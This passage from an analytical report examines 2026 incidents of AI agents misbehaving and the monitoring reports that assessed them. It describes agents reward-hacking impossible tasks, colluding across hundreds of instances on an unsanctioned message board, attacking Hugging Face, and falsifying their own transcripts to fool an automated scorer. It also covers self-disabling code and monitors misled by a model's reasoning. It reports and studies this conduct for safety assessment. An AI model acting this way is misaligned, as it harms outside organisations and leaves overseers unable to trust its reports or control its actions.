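The incidents therefore support the zeal explanation, but they also show that a zealous motive does little to limit the damage. Anthropic says they changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults can be. In April, it had written that Mythos Preview's willingness to misbehave to complete difficult tasks did not imply a significantly elevated risk of significantly harmful actions. The incidents do not strictly refute this, because none of them involved Mythos Preview and the April assessment was chiefly concerned with actions that could make a global catastrophe much more likely. A break-in at one company is serious but far less severe than that.

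The permissions episode is more worrying than its modest consequences suggest because, as far as outsiders know, it happened in ordinary use. The models in the four incidents had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic thinks behaviour like theirs is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, but not well. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear how often they would take such actions on real systems.

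### The Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic's four incidents each involved one agent at a time, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The fullest outside account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether they can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some were GPT-5.6 Sol and others were an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in the attack.

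The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they had to use could not produce a working attack. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the message board they could generate the right answer to any of the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they began working together to fool it. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which was a lesser aim.

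Hundreds of agents had attacked another company for information about that check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included in its version of the test.

This resembles the permissions episode on a much larger scale. In both cases, agents could not finish their task in the permitted way, looked for another way, and used skills that are also useful for ordinary work. Agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their assigned task, much as early versions of Mythos Preview seem to have recognised that some of their actions were forbidden.

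| | Permissions episode | Anthropic's four incidents | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Internal coding session | Hacking exercises | Hacking test |
| Instructed to attack something | None reported | Yes, a fictional target | Yes, but not Hugging Face |
| Agents involved | One, as far as is known | One in each run | About 700 in the attack |
| Concealment | Self-disabling code, with a disputed purpose | None found | Some falsified transcripts |
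| Outside organisations affected | None reported | Yes | Yes |

In July, agents at OpenAI went further in concealing their actions than agents had in any earlier case known to METR. None of the 44 incidents in METR's earlier catalogue involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its transcript. The OpenAI agents extensively researched how to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but a falsified transcript can also mislead a human investigator.

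The cooperation is harder to explain as eagerness to complete an assigned task. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An agent concerned only with its own score would not have taken that risk. Another agent acted as a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Still, the group wanted a way for all its members to pass the test, so its aim came from the tasks OpenAI had set. The agents had apparently turned many separate assignments into a shared project that none of their instructions mentioned.

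Whether this was a rogue deployment is debatable. OpenAI had started the agents, but it had not permitted them to communicate or to attack another company. The operation was large but does not seem to have been robust. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, which suggests it depended on OpenAI's test continuing. The investigation did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, so this conclusion applies only to the week Wijk and colleagues examined.

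One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The attack provides little direct evidence about Mythos Preview, which came from a different company. But it answers the objection that zeal can cause only small, isolated accidents. When many copies of similar models meet the same obstacle, they can all show the same fault at once and help one another get past the obstacle.

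### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its previous models. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk at this model's level of ability, but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

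Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating to low. It assessed the situation as of mid-July, mainly for Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The first of the eight claims in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without getting caught. Other claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment across the model's behaviour is very unlikely.

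The permissions episode is known misalignment, since Anthropic has observed and described the behaviour. The claim about unnoticed misalignment depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic's not having found anything worse is good evidence that nothing worse exists if models cannot hide their misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence if they can. Anthropic lists this dependence among the report's limitations, along with the possibility of relevant abilities changing suddenly as models grow.

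METR's assessment followed on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

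The review was light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. But Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change before publication. The assessment is so critical that it is unlikely to have been softened much.

The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. If the risk is low mainly because models cannot yet do enough, it will rise as they improve unless something else changes. METR's May finding also suggests that limited ability is keeping the risk low, because models lacked the means to make rogue deployments highly robust.

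### Weaker monitoring

Monitoring might compensate for greater capability, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that monitoring is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. When one AI model reviews another's work, monitorability depends on the reviewed model leaving evidence that the reviewer can interpret.

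In its tests, AISI found that new models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better than earlier models at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models that testers told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes also got past a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

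Some of these tests measure what models can do on request, so they do not show that models hide their reasoning unprompted. But monitoring can fail even if a model is not trying to defeat it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its recent incidents, the monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning was so persuasive that the monitors also treated the claim as true. Monitors that check actions as they happen, and can block them, caught the behaviour reliably.

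The permissions episode was unusually easy to interpret because the model wrote openly about what it was doing. A later model could take the same actions and write much less about them. Its developers might still find the altered file, but they would have less evidence of whether the model had been finishing a task or pursuing something else. Anthropic's case in April against a hidden aim relied largely on having looked for one and found nothing, and that argument will be weaker for models that are harder to monitor.
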